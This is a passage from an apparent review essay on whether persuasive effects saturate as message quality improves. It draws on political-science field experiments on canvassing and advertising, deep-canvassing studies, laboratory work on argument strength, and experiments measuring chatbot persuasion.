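# Does persuasive effect saturate with message quality? Evidence from political science and AI experiments

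## What it would mean for persuasion to saturate, and how it is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do by sending them messages, rather than by paying or forcing them. Advertisers, psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested it since the early twentieth century, in part to learn whether a message's effect keeps growing as the message gets better. If each improvement adds less than the one before, persuasion has diminishing returns. Persuasion saturates as its effect approaches a ceiling, which is a level that no improvement can exceed.

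*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) pools 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones, and its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate is zero. Yet conversations with large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have moved attitudes by ten points or more on a 100-point scale, according to earlier studies cited in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured effects of about 13 to 14 points in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems may write better messages, but the two literatures also differ in what they measure, whom they study, and how much attention the audience pays. Those differences alone could produce much of the gap.

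### Experiments and control groups

To measure persuasion, a researcher randomly assigns people to get a message or to be in a control group, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else. The persuasive effect is the average difference between the groups afterwards. Random assignment is needed because campaigns pick friendly streets to canvass, so if a canvassed street votes for the campaign's candidate, that doesn't show the canvassing worked.

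In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale. They were then randomly assigned to talk with a persuader or with a chatbot that discussed something neutral and non-political, and afterwards they rated the policy again. Comparing the two groups removes any change caused merely by typing for a quarter of an hour and seeing the same question twice. With about a thousand conversations for each type of human persuader, the margin of error was roughly 1.5 points either way.

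In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, show them a message and question them in the same study. In a field experiment, people encounter the message in ordinary life, through a knock on the door or a leaflet, and the outcome may be a public record of who voted. Participants in a survey experiment attend to the message because they are paid to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was 14 percent, and the guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent, so even specialists have no agreed rate for converting survey results into field results.

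### What a point is worth

On a 0–100 attitude scale, an effect of ten points means that the average answer was ten points higher in the treated group than in the control group. For a vote or a yes/no question, it means that ten more people in every hundred gave that answer than in the control group. There is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. If the scale's midpoint is 50, moving everyone in an audience from 30 to 40 raises the average by ten points without changing anyone's side, while moving everyone from 48 to 52 raises it by only four points but changes everyone's side.

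An experiment by Chen and colleagues on college benefits for undocumented immigrants measured persuasion in both scale points and percentage points. A chatbot raised support by 0.363 on a 1–5 index, or about 9 points when rescaled to 0–100. It raised the share of people who agreed that such immigrants should pay the lower tuition rates of state residents by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, both effects were about 5 points. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the index averages three questions and the share uses one. Percentage points can also measure amounts of money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus from which they could donate to charity, and AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence.

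Relative percentages can also make small gains look large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. For an effect of 10 points, that is a gain of about 5 points.

Researchers who pool studies with different scales often divide each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. A ten-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.29 if it is 35. Some of that spread comes from measurement error. In *Messages Received*, Bartels (1993) analysed American National Election Study data from people interviewed three times during the 1980 campaign, and estimated that random noise made up about 40 percent of the variance in most of the respondents'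 political perceptions. That much noise shrinks a standardized effect by a little over a fifth, even if people's opinions move just as far.

### Strength, amount and fit

"Message quality" covers three inputs that may affect persuasion differently. The first is argument quality, the strength of the reasons. Researchers have to measure it independently of the persuasion it is meant to explain, because otherwise "better arguments persuade more" is true by definition. The second is the amount of information, which researchers can measure as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The third is how well the message fits the recipient. Personalization changes a message to suit what the persuader knows about the recipient, while microtargeting uses such data to choose among ready-made messages.

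Experiments seldom change only one of these. Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write as briefly and as slowly as human debaters. It then made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 0–100 scale, although it was still told to use the same information-heavy strategy. A researcher who had only the ratings would have concluded that the reasoning got worse.

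Measuring an input poorly can also hide its effect. When Bartels corrected for error in survey answers, he found that ordinary estimates had understated the influence of television news and newspapers, sometimes by as much as half. Ratings of argument strength are probably at least as noisy as answers about watching the news, so a weak relation between rated quality and persuasion is poor evidence that quality has stopped mattering.

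### The possible response curves

If *q* is the amount of some input and *E* is the persuasive effect, the simplest possibility is a straight line, *E* = *b*·*q*, on which the hundredth claim adds as much as the first. On a logarithmic curve, *E* = *a* + *b*·ln *q*, every doubling of the input adds the same amount, so going from 100 claims to 200 adds only as much as going from 10 to 20. A saturating curve, *E* = *Emax*·*q*/(*q* + *k*), rises towards a limit of *Emax* and reaches half of it when *q* equals *k*. An inverted U, for instance *E* = *b*·*q* − *c*·*q*², peaks at *q* = *b*/(2*c*) and then falls.

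People misread the logarithmic curve most often. Its returns diminish forever, but it has no ceiling. Showing that the tenth fact adds less than the second therefore demonstrates diminishing returns, but it is not evidence for or against a ceiling.

Saturating and logarithmic curves are hard to tell apart, as an invented example shows. If a saturating curve has *Emax* = 20 and *k* = 20, the logarithmic curve that matches it at *q* = 10 and *q* = 40 has *a* = −4.4 and *b* = 4.8.

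| Input *q* | Effect on the saturating curve | Effect on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 80 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 19.0 | 24.4 |

Between 10 and 40, the curves are never more than about 0.05 points apart, a thirtieth of the margin of error mentioned above. Even at 80, the gap is under a point. It isn't obvious until 400 that one curve is leveling off and the other is not. So a study whose richest message contains four times as much as its poorest cannot show whether there is a ceiling, however good its fit to the data.

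A curve with no ceiling can still rise so slowly that it has one in practice. On the logarithmic curve in the example, an effect of 30 points takes an input of 1,280, 64 times the input needed for 10 points. A canvasser could not supply that much, but software that produces three hundred words in under a second might, although people would still have to read what it writes.

The units used to measure message quality also matter. If judges rate arguments from 1 to 7, we don't know whether the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, and renumbering the ratings can turn a curve into a straight line. But if no argument moves people by more than 20 points, that ceiling remains however the ratings are numbered.

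Bartels's model of opinion change gives a theoretical reason to expect a saturating curve, at least for information. Bartels modelled a person's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion, *θ*, and the position a message points to, *μ*. The weights are the person's certainty in the old opinion, *π*, and the information behind the message, *ω*. The new opinion is (*π*·*θ* + *ω*·*μ*)/(*π* + *ω*), and subtracting *θ* leaves a shift of (*μ* − *θ*)·*ω*/(*ω* + *π*). Bartels does not draw the curve, but this is the saturating formula, with the gap between person and message as *Emax* and prior certainty as *k*. The invented example exactly matches the case of a person at 40, with a certainty of 20, who hears a message pointing to 60.

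If that person were ten times as certain, like a voter who made up her mind about the candidates years ago, ten units of information would move her by 0.95 points instead of 6.7. This difference in certainty alone could explain some of the gap between near-zero campaign effects and double-digit AI effects, since the AI experiments mostly concern policies that people have probably thought about less. Bartels called the model a useful accounting device and left open whether people really reason that way.

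Persuasive effect can also decline instead of levelling off. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed climate messages to 845 people. Among those with a bias against scientific authority, repetition made the messages more tiring and harder to follow, and support for action on climate change fell. Among those with the opposite bias, support rose. Averaging two such groups could make repetition appear to have no effect, which could be mistaken for saturation.

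### Receiving a message and accepting it

All of these curves assume that people receive the message. The political scientist John Zaller built his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* around two steps: a person must first receive a message and then accept it. As Dobrzynska and Blais summarize it in *The RAS Model* (2005), reception depends mostly on how closely someone follows politics, and acceptance depends on whether the message suits the person's values. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also quicker to notice when a message conflicts with what they believe.

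Paying more attention can therefore make people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Suppose inattentive people have a 20 percent chance of receiving a hostile message and a 50 percent chance of accepting it once received. For the moderately attentive, the chances are 50 and 40 percent, and for the very attentive, 90 and 10 percent. Multiplying each pair gives 10, 20 and 9 percent, so the moderately attentive change most.

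Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, traces the two-step idea to earlier work, including a 1968 study by the social psychologist William McGuire. McGuire also drew up a chain of twelve steps, which The Communication Initiative lists. It starts with exposure, attention and comprehension, and goes on through yielding and memory to decisions and behaviour. If nine people in ten get past each step, 28 percent complete all twelve.

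Zaller's account of who resists persuasion is less well supported than the division into steps. Dobrzynska and Blais tested it on the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on free trade with the United States. Reception went roughly as he predicted. Among the most politically aware third, 65 percent knew where the parties stood, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. But among people who had received the messages, greater awareness did not strengthen the link between values and opinion. Zaller still considers the core model sound, but he concedes that partisans often repeat their party's positions in surveys and give them little weight when they vote. This is a reason for caution about any effect measured only in attitudes.

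According to the Masaryk University handout *Zaller's RAS Model*, his theory also holds that people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and that recent ones come to mind most easily. An attitude question asked a minute after a conversation therefore partly records what is fresh in the person's mind.

### Total influence as a product

Put together, these steps give a formula for the influence of a single round of messages:

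total influence = people reached × share who attend × effect on those who attend × retention

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later date. Chen and colleagues bought social media advertisements that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations. Their experiment's immediate effect was 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later, so those conversations would have a lasting effect on about 57,000 people. Chen and colleagues call these votes, which is generous because the experiment changed answers about tuition fees. They also assume that the chatbot works as well on strangers from social media as on paid survey participants.

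Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. On the saturating curve above, raising the input from 80 to 400 increases the effect by 19 percent, while getting 1.8 percent of people to talk instead of 0.9 percent doubles total influence. Total influence can therefore keep growing even after the effect of each conversation has reached a ceiling. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has neglected exposure, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more across digital content than persuasiveness per exposure does.

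However, the terms are not independent. A message with more content takes longer to read and may lose some readers. People who choose to read a message may also be easier or harder to persuade than those who do not.

### False ceilings

A measuring scale with an upper limit can make persuasion appear to saturate when it hasn't. Someone who already answers 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, however good the message. Imagine that half an audience starts at 50 and half at 90, and that four messages of increasing strength would move everyone up by 10, 20, 40 and 80 points if the scale had no upper limit. A researcher would record average effects of 10, 15, 25 and 30 points. The measured effect levels off at 30 because by then everyone has reached the top of the scale.

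A similar effect may explain some of the results of Hackenburg and colleagues. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of prior agreement and 3.7 points among people three quarters of the way up. They suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. These people may also have heard the best arguments before, which would be genuine saturation. We cannot tell the two explanations apart using a bounded scale.

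For yes/no outcomes there is a partial remedy. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, report results as a persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already convinced:

*f* = 100 × (*yT* − *yC*)/(*eT* − *eC*) × 1/(1 − *y0*)

Here *yT* and *yC* are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, *eT* and *eC* are the shares who received it, and *y0* is the share who would have done it without a message. In their example, leaflets raise turnout by only one percentage point, but just 10 percent of the treatment group got a leaflet, and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

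The persuasion rate estimates the share of unconvinced people whom a message wins over. If everyone receives the message, a rise in agreement from 50 to 60 percent and a rise from 80 to 84 percent both give a rate of 20 percent. An effect that seems to shrink as agreement grows may therefore be a constant effect on fewer unconvinced people. However, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula for the rate often overstates the true share won over.

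## What field experiments on campaign contact and canvassing find

For more than two decades, political scientists have worked with American election campaigns to randomly assign which voters receive leaflets, phone calls, home visits and advertisements. Most of these experiments find that contact shortly before a general election hardly changes whom people vote for. Contact has a larger effect in other kinds of election, and when canvassers hold a different kind of conversation.

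### The 49 experiments

For *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tried to collect every public study of how mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television or online advertising affected votes or opinions of candidates. They started with a list from an earlier article on methods, sent it to several email lists, and asked most of the studies' authors whether it was complete. They included only studies with a credible way to separate the effect of contact from the campaign's choice of whom to contact, and most of these were randomized trials. They also learned of at least five experiments that found no effect and were never written up, so the available studies probably slightly overrepresent successful experiments.

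To make the studies comparable, Kalla and Broockman converted the results to percentage points of vote share. Where they could, they used the effect on people the campaign reached, so that people it missed did not dilute the estimate. They also ignored effects in subgroups that the original researchers had picked out after seeing the data, because with many subgroups, a few will seem to respond just by chance.

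| Contest and contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, with the new studies added | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured soon after | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
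| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The top row is the basis for the claim that the effect is zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from it is that contact persuades one voter in 800, and at most about one in 175. The 29 estimates behind it vary about as much as they would by chance, so there is no sign that a few campaigns had found a more persuasive approach than the others. But most of the estimates are so imprecise that this comparison could easily miss real differences.

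The average of zero also depends heavily on one of the 29 estimates. Weighting each estimate by its precision reproduces the published average, and it gives about 72 percent of the weight to a single mail experiment that Gerber published in 2004, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Without that experiment, the average rises to about 0.44 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to 1.23. That average is still small, but the upper end of the interval would mean one voter in 80.

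Door-to-door conversation should be the strongest form of contact, but the older evidence on it was poor. Eight earlier studies of personal contact near a general election found an average effect of −2 percentage points, give or take more than three. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organization. Working America first recruited voters to an online survey on many political, social and cultural questions. Its canvassers then visited the respondents and delivered either a political script or an unrelated placebo. Later surveys went to everyone who had come to the door. People who open the door to a placebo should resemble people who open it to a political message, so the researchers could compare the two groups directly.

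The political script was conventional but tailored to each voter. Canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate the voter preferred, then described the candidates' records on that issue. Four of the experiments measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. Their average effect was about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of about two points.

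In *Hear This*, a *Guardian* column, Monbiot (2026) argues that such results are evidence about bad canvassing, not about voters. Kalla and Broockman had looked for evidence on this point and found that the same organization had succeeded elsewhere. It raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, measured a week after the visits. In North Carolina in 2016 it raised turnout by nearly two points, 43 percent more than earlier turnout experiments would have predicted. Incompetent canvassers are therefore an unlikely explanation. But all nine studies used one organization and one style of script, so another kind of conversation might have worked.

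### Early and late contact

Campaigns seem to do better when they start early, but the gains rarely last. In four cases, researchers measured the effect of early contact twice, and in three of those cases they also tested the same kind of contact near the election. Effects are in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured early | Early contact, measured near or after the election | Late contact |
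|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements for Rick Perry, running for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, 2016 Ohio Senate election | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, 2015 Washington state special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | no test |

Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern through party labels and competing information. Months before an election, a leaflet may mention something the voter isn't otherwise thinking about. By the autumn, the news has covered the candidates, both sides have made their case, and most voters have defaulted to their party's candidate. Fewer Americans than in the past hold views that conflict with their party's, so most facts about a candidate now give them more reason to vote as they would have anyway.

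The Ohio canvass supports this best, because the gap between its early and late effects is too large to attribute to chance. The mail experiment is weaker evidence because its late estimate of 1.6 points has a margin of error of more than four, which makes it compatible with both no effect and the early mailing's three points. All four cases also began with a significant effect, and unusually large estimates tend to shrink when measured again, even if nothing has changed. Early contact didn't always work. Working America's canvass in Ohio in late May and early June had no measurable effect on the Senate race, and its August canvass shifted Senate preferences but not presidential ones.

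### Where contact does persuade

Party labels don't distinguish the candidates in a primary, and they don't appear beside ballot measures, where voters decide a policy directly. The evidence that contact works is firm for ballot measures. For primaries, Kalla and Broockman describe the effects as clear and significant, but their pooled interval runs from below zero to above ten. One experiment in North Carolina covered races with and without party labels. Canvassers left voters leaflets about the governor's race and about a nonpartisan seat on the state Supreme Court. The leaflets raised support by roughly 3.5 percentage points in the governor's race and 9 in the court race, but the margins of error were about 5 and 8 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

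Voters also tend to know little about contests without party labels, so these results don't show whether party loyalty or existing knowledge blocks persuasion. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to separate the two during the 2020 presidential election. New information should matter little if voters simply stick with their party, but if they weigh it against what they already know, it should matter most where they know least. Broockman and Kalla ran four survey experiments with 113,742 participants and 291 messages. Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info* reports that voters moved more when they got information about the candidate they knew less about, that messages with more information persuaded more, and that some people abandoned their party's candidate.

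That fits Bartels's formula, in which the more certain people are of an old opinion, the less new information moves it. It is also direct evidence that a message's content still matters in a presidential election. But participants in a survey experiment see the message in isolation. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that research that isolates one element from the noise of a real campaign probably overstates its effect in the field, partly because voters' party identities are less active at the time of the research.

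A few campaigns have persuaded people late in a general election by finding voters to whom the message was news. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and mailed only those who shared its position. Many of them hadn't realized that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The mailing corrected their beliefs and shifted their votes by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). In 2016, Working America used its early experiments to learn which voters responded, then sent canvassers to similar people. In North Carolina this meant dropping many white voters, because leaflets about the governor had pushed them the other way. Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate in *What Campaigns Need to Know* that in one state such targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

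The evidence for the Working America result is weaker than a randomized comparison, because it comes from comparing changes in opinion between voters canvassers reached and voters they didn't. The comparison is valid only if the two groups' opinions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Kalla and Broockman say that all these late successes could be flukes. The method is also hard for other campaigns to copy, because most voters don't answer surveys and few campaigns can pay for large experiments months in advance.

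### A whole campaign in France, and a whole platform's advertisements

Most of the American experiments measure the effect of one more contact. If a hundred contacts each moved one voter in a thousand, no single experiment would detect the effect, but together the contacts could decide an election. Two much larger studies come closer to measuring the total effect.

Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, studied François Hollande's 2012 campaign for the French presidency, in which supporters knocked on five million doors. Pons randomized by precinct, the smallest unit for which France records votes, so he could use official results, while most other studies rely on surveys. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, the experiment covered 4,674 precincts and 5.02 million voters. The visits did not change turnout, but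 they raised Hollande's share of the first-round vote and accounted for a quarter of his winning margin in the second round. That margin was a little over three percentage points, so the visits added somewhat less than one point to it. The effect largely persisted in later elections.

Pons told the American Economic Association that the campaign appeared to have won over people who planned to vote but hadn't decided between Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy. He also said people were surprised to find a campaigner at the door because the practice was fairly new in France. Either fact could explain why visits worked better there than in the United States. Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, studied 62 elections in ten countries and found that between 17 and 29 percent of voters make up their minds in the last two months before an election. The share who change their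 minds that late is much smaller in the United States than in the other democracies, according to *Study finds political campaigns may change the choices of voters* (2023). Canvassers in the United States therefore meet fewer persuadable voters than canvassers in France do, regardless of their message.

In the other study, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiments included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Without the intervention, the average Facebook participant would have seen 132 political advertisements in that time. For another group on Facebook, the researchers removed only the political advertisements targeted using advertisers' own data, such as lists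 of names or records of website visits.

Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, opinions of Donald Trump, turnout, or any other main outcome. They could rule out an effect on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations, which is about 0.6 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 25. They also found no effect on attitudes or votes among the users likely to see the most advertisements.

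Allcott and colleagues' result for votes is less precise. On Facebook, seeing the advertisements gave a user's own party an estimated 2.0 additional net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes, so this is about one percentage point of vote share on Kalla and Broockman's measure. That would be a sizable effect for such cheap advertising. They can rule out more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of spending, but television advertising returned about six in an earlier study, so the Facebook advertisements could have been ineffective or much more cost-effective than television.

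The experiment is a poor test of persuasive messages because most of the advertisements had other purposes. Of the presidential advertisements that participants saw, 26 percent were meant to persuade and 46 percent were meant to raise money. Most went to people who already supported the party that paid for them, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than decided voters. Even if every advertisement had made a much better argument, most would still have reached people who already agreed.

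### Getting people to vote

Campaign contact affects whether Americans vote more reliably than it affects whom they vote for. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary, a 2013 meta-analysis by Green, McGrath and Aronow found clearly positive effects on turnout. The effects are smaller in competitive general elections, especially in presidential years, but they don't disappear. In its North Carolina experiment, Working America raised turnout in the same year that its persuasion scripts there failed to change presidential or Senate votes.

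Someone who prefers a candidate but often stays home can act on a reminder to vote without giving up any belief, and her party loyalty helps the canvasser. To switch candidates, she would have to decide that she was wrong about them, and usually about which party's candidate to trust. She has probably also heard many arguments against switching and very few for staying home.

A voter who switches from the opponent is worth two net votes, while a new voter adds one if she supports the campaign and subtracts one if she doesn't. If 100 conversations about turnout produce two new voters, and 80 percent of such people support the campaign, it gains 1.2 net votes. At the pooled estimate of 0.58 percentage points, 100 conversations aimed at persuasion would also gain about 1.2. The choice between turnout and persuasion therefore depends on how well the campaign can identify its supporters, and on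 whether the true persuasive effect is 0.58 points or zero, which Kalla and Broockman think is more likely.

The French experiment had the opposite result, changing votes but not turnout. Behavior is therefore not always easier to change than opinion, and the American pattern is probably specific to elections with strong party loyalties and few undecided voters.

Turnout research also gives reason not to treat a small effect as a limit, because better messages have increased the effect of the same kind of contact. Kalla and Broockman note that ideas from psychology have several times produced sizable effects from kinds of contact that researchers had thought were weak.

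### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with the voter, usually for about ten minutes. In May 2015 *Science* retracted a canvassing study by LaCour and Green after LaCour, who denied the accusations against him, said the original data had been destroyed. Broockman and Kalla (2016) then actually tested the method in Miami. PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* reports that 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters there, after the county had banned discrimination against transgender people. Canvassers talked about transgender people and asked voters to recall being judged for being different. *Durably reducing transphobia* reports that one conversation reduced prejudice for at least three months.

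That experiment did not show why the conversation worked, because the conversation combined stories, listening, basic facts and an effort to see another person's point of view. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) examined the method's components in three experiments with a total of 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters.

In the experiment on unauthorized immigration, 7,870 people in Tennessee and California completed a first survey. The researchers randomly assigned them to a full conversation, an abbreviated one or a placebo. The full conversation included an exchange of stories and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. The abbreviated one left out the stories but kept the supportive arguments and the correction of common misconceptions, which made it similar to ordinary canvassing. Canvassers reached 2,374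 people between August and October 2018, while President Trump was campaigning against immigration.

| Time after the conversation | Full conversation, effect on policy views (standard deviations) | Full conversation, reduction in prejudice (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1 month | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 3–6 months | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The last figure for prejudice falls just short of statistical significance. The abbreviated conversation had no detectable effect. Averaged over the three surveys, the two versions differed by 0.06 standard deviations for policy views and 0.05 for prejudice, and both differences were significant.

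These effects are small. The average share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is two points on a 0–100 scale, compared with the 13 or 14 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured immediately after conversations with AI. The comparison is unfair to the canvassers, because their average includes people who opened the door and then declined to talk, and their effect was still present months later.

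Kalla and Broockman conclude that the stories were primarily responsible. I expect the stories contributed, but the conditions being compared also differ in other ways.

The full conversation averaged 11 minutes and the abbreviated one five, so removing the stories also cut the contact time by more than half. A third version that added six minutes of argument to the abbreviated conversation would have shown whether the time or the stories mattered.

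The other two experiments again tested conversations meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. In one version, canvassers showed a video of a transgender woman's experience and neither told nor asked for personal stories. This still reduced prejudice, so voters do not have to draw a parallel with their own lives. In the other experiment, callers held the conversations by telephone, and the overall effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 in the doorstep experiment. A caller who holds more than twice as many conversations per hour as a canvasser would still change more minds in total.

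*Listen for a change?*, by Santoro and colleagues (2025), separated the effect of stories from the effect of listening, which the work above did not. In the study, 1,485 Americans each had a video conversation of about ten minutes with a trained professional canvasser. The researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practiced high-quality, non-judgmental listening. They measured attitudes immediately and again five weeks later.

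The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the change lasted. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more thoroughly, but it did not make the story more persuasive. Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* points out that scholars and practitioners had promoted listening for decades on the theory that it lowers people's defenses. The finding also casts doubt on Monbiot's claim that "Radical Listening" is the way to transform politics.

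Listening may still help on a doorstep by keeping more voters in the conversation long enough to hear the story, even if it doesn't make the story more persuasive. About 30 percent of the people whom canvassers reached for the full conversation on immigration did not finish it. Santoro and colleagues' participants were already in a scheduled conversation, whereas a voter at home can shut the door. An experiment in which nearly everyone stays to the end would not detect the benefit of keeping people talking.

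### Whether small effects imply saturation

Saturation concerns the slope of the response curve, while an effect near zero shows only the curve's height at one point. In the earlier example of Bartels's model, doubling the information in the message nearly doubles the very certain voter's shift, from 0.95 points to 1.8, but increases the less certain voter's shift by only half, from 6.7 points to 10. The voter who barely responds is therefore further from saturation. On this model, most of the American null results would sit near the bottom of the curve, where better messages increase the effect almost in proportion, though the gains are tiny.

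Kalla and Broockman considered a different kind of saturation, in which one more contact does nothing because voters have already had so many. A hundred leaflets might change votes even if the hundred-and-first doesn't. They respond that the vast majority of voters in their studies had received no other persuasive visit at the door, and that contact still works in hotly contested primaries and ballot measures. Canvassing alone is therefore unlikely to have saturated voters, but political information from all sources could still have done so. Kalla and Broockman come close to saying this themselves when they theorize that, by election day, voters have retained nearly everything they care to know.

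Even if that is right, it limits the effect of repeating a message more than the effect of improving it. The Oregon mailing gave people information they had missed about a senator, on an issue they cared about, and it changed votes late in a general election. The 2020 survey experiments also found larger effects from more informative messages. Campaigns seem to run out of relevant facts that voters haven't already heard, and they run out sooner for a presidential candidate than for a ballot measure.

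Inattention could easily explain the weak effects of mail and Facebook advertisements, which people can ignore, but not the failure of face-to-face conversations with canvassers. Opposing campaigns cannot have canceled the effects by targeting the treated voters with their own messages, because they didn't know who those voters were. But they could have already made voters in both the treatment and control groups harder to persuade.

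The best field evidence on message quality comes from experiments that vary the conversation but keep the topic and canvassers the same. In the immigration experiment, the version with stories had a detectable effect and the conventional version did not. Testing only the conventional version might have led researchers to conclude that doorstep persuasion on immigration had reached its limit. But the experiment compared two kinds of message on a policy question. It did not test how much more persuasive a stronger argument is than a weaker one, or whether either kind of message would change votes for president.

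Field experiments are unlikely to answer that soon, because the effects are small. Suppose one script shifts votes by 0.5 percentage points and a better one by 1.0. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in an evenly divided electorate, canvassers would need to talk with about 157,000 voters per script. Surveying voters beforehand would reduce that number, perhaps severalfold. The immigration experiment, which was large by the field's standards, reached 2,374 people across its three conditions.

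## How much stronger arguments and better-tested messages add

Better messages persuade more in experiments with students in a laboratory or paid survey participants, where researchers can compare strong and weak arguments far more cheaply than on doorsteps. Political advertisements differ only slightly in their effects, while arguments about less familiar policies can differ a lot. Even professionals can rarely predict which message will persuade most.

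### Strong and weak arguments in the laboratory

The standard laboratory method comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message. According to the theory, people judge a message by its arguments if they are willing and able to think carefully about it. Otherwise, they rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's credentials.

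In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had American students listen to a proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that their university might introduce the exam the next year, and others that it would not arrive for ten years. Half of each group heard strong arguments, such as evidence that test scores had recovered at universities with these exams. The other half heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Argument strength had a large effect on students who might have to take the exam and a much smaller effect on the others, who were more influenced by whether the source was an expert. Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of similar experiments supports the prediction that argument strength matters more when people think carefully.

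If a campaign's best-argued leaflet does no better than its worst, readers may not be thinking about either. In that case, better arguments would still work on an attentive audience.

Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments into strong and weak by asking a separate group to write down their thoughts about each one, not by applying a theory of good reasoning. Arguments that drew mostly favorable thoughts counted as strong, and those that drew mostly unfavorable thoughts counted as weak. This measure of strength is circular, because an argument that makes people think well of a proposal will usually persuade them. The circularity matters less for the prediction about careful thinking, because both groups of students heard the same arguments, but it means the experiments cannot show what makes an argument good.

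One solution is to judge arguments by independent rules, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) does. For example, if an argument explains one fact by another, a critic can ask whether there is reason to doubt the first fact. An argument may also be weak because it is irrelevant to the claim.

*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* describes an experiment suggesting that the usual strong and weak messages differ in two ways at once. It draws on the theory of Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which an attitude is a sum over the consequences that a person expects:

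*A* = Σ *bᵢ*·*eᵢ*

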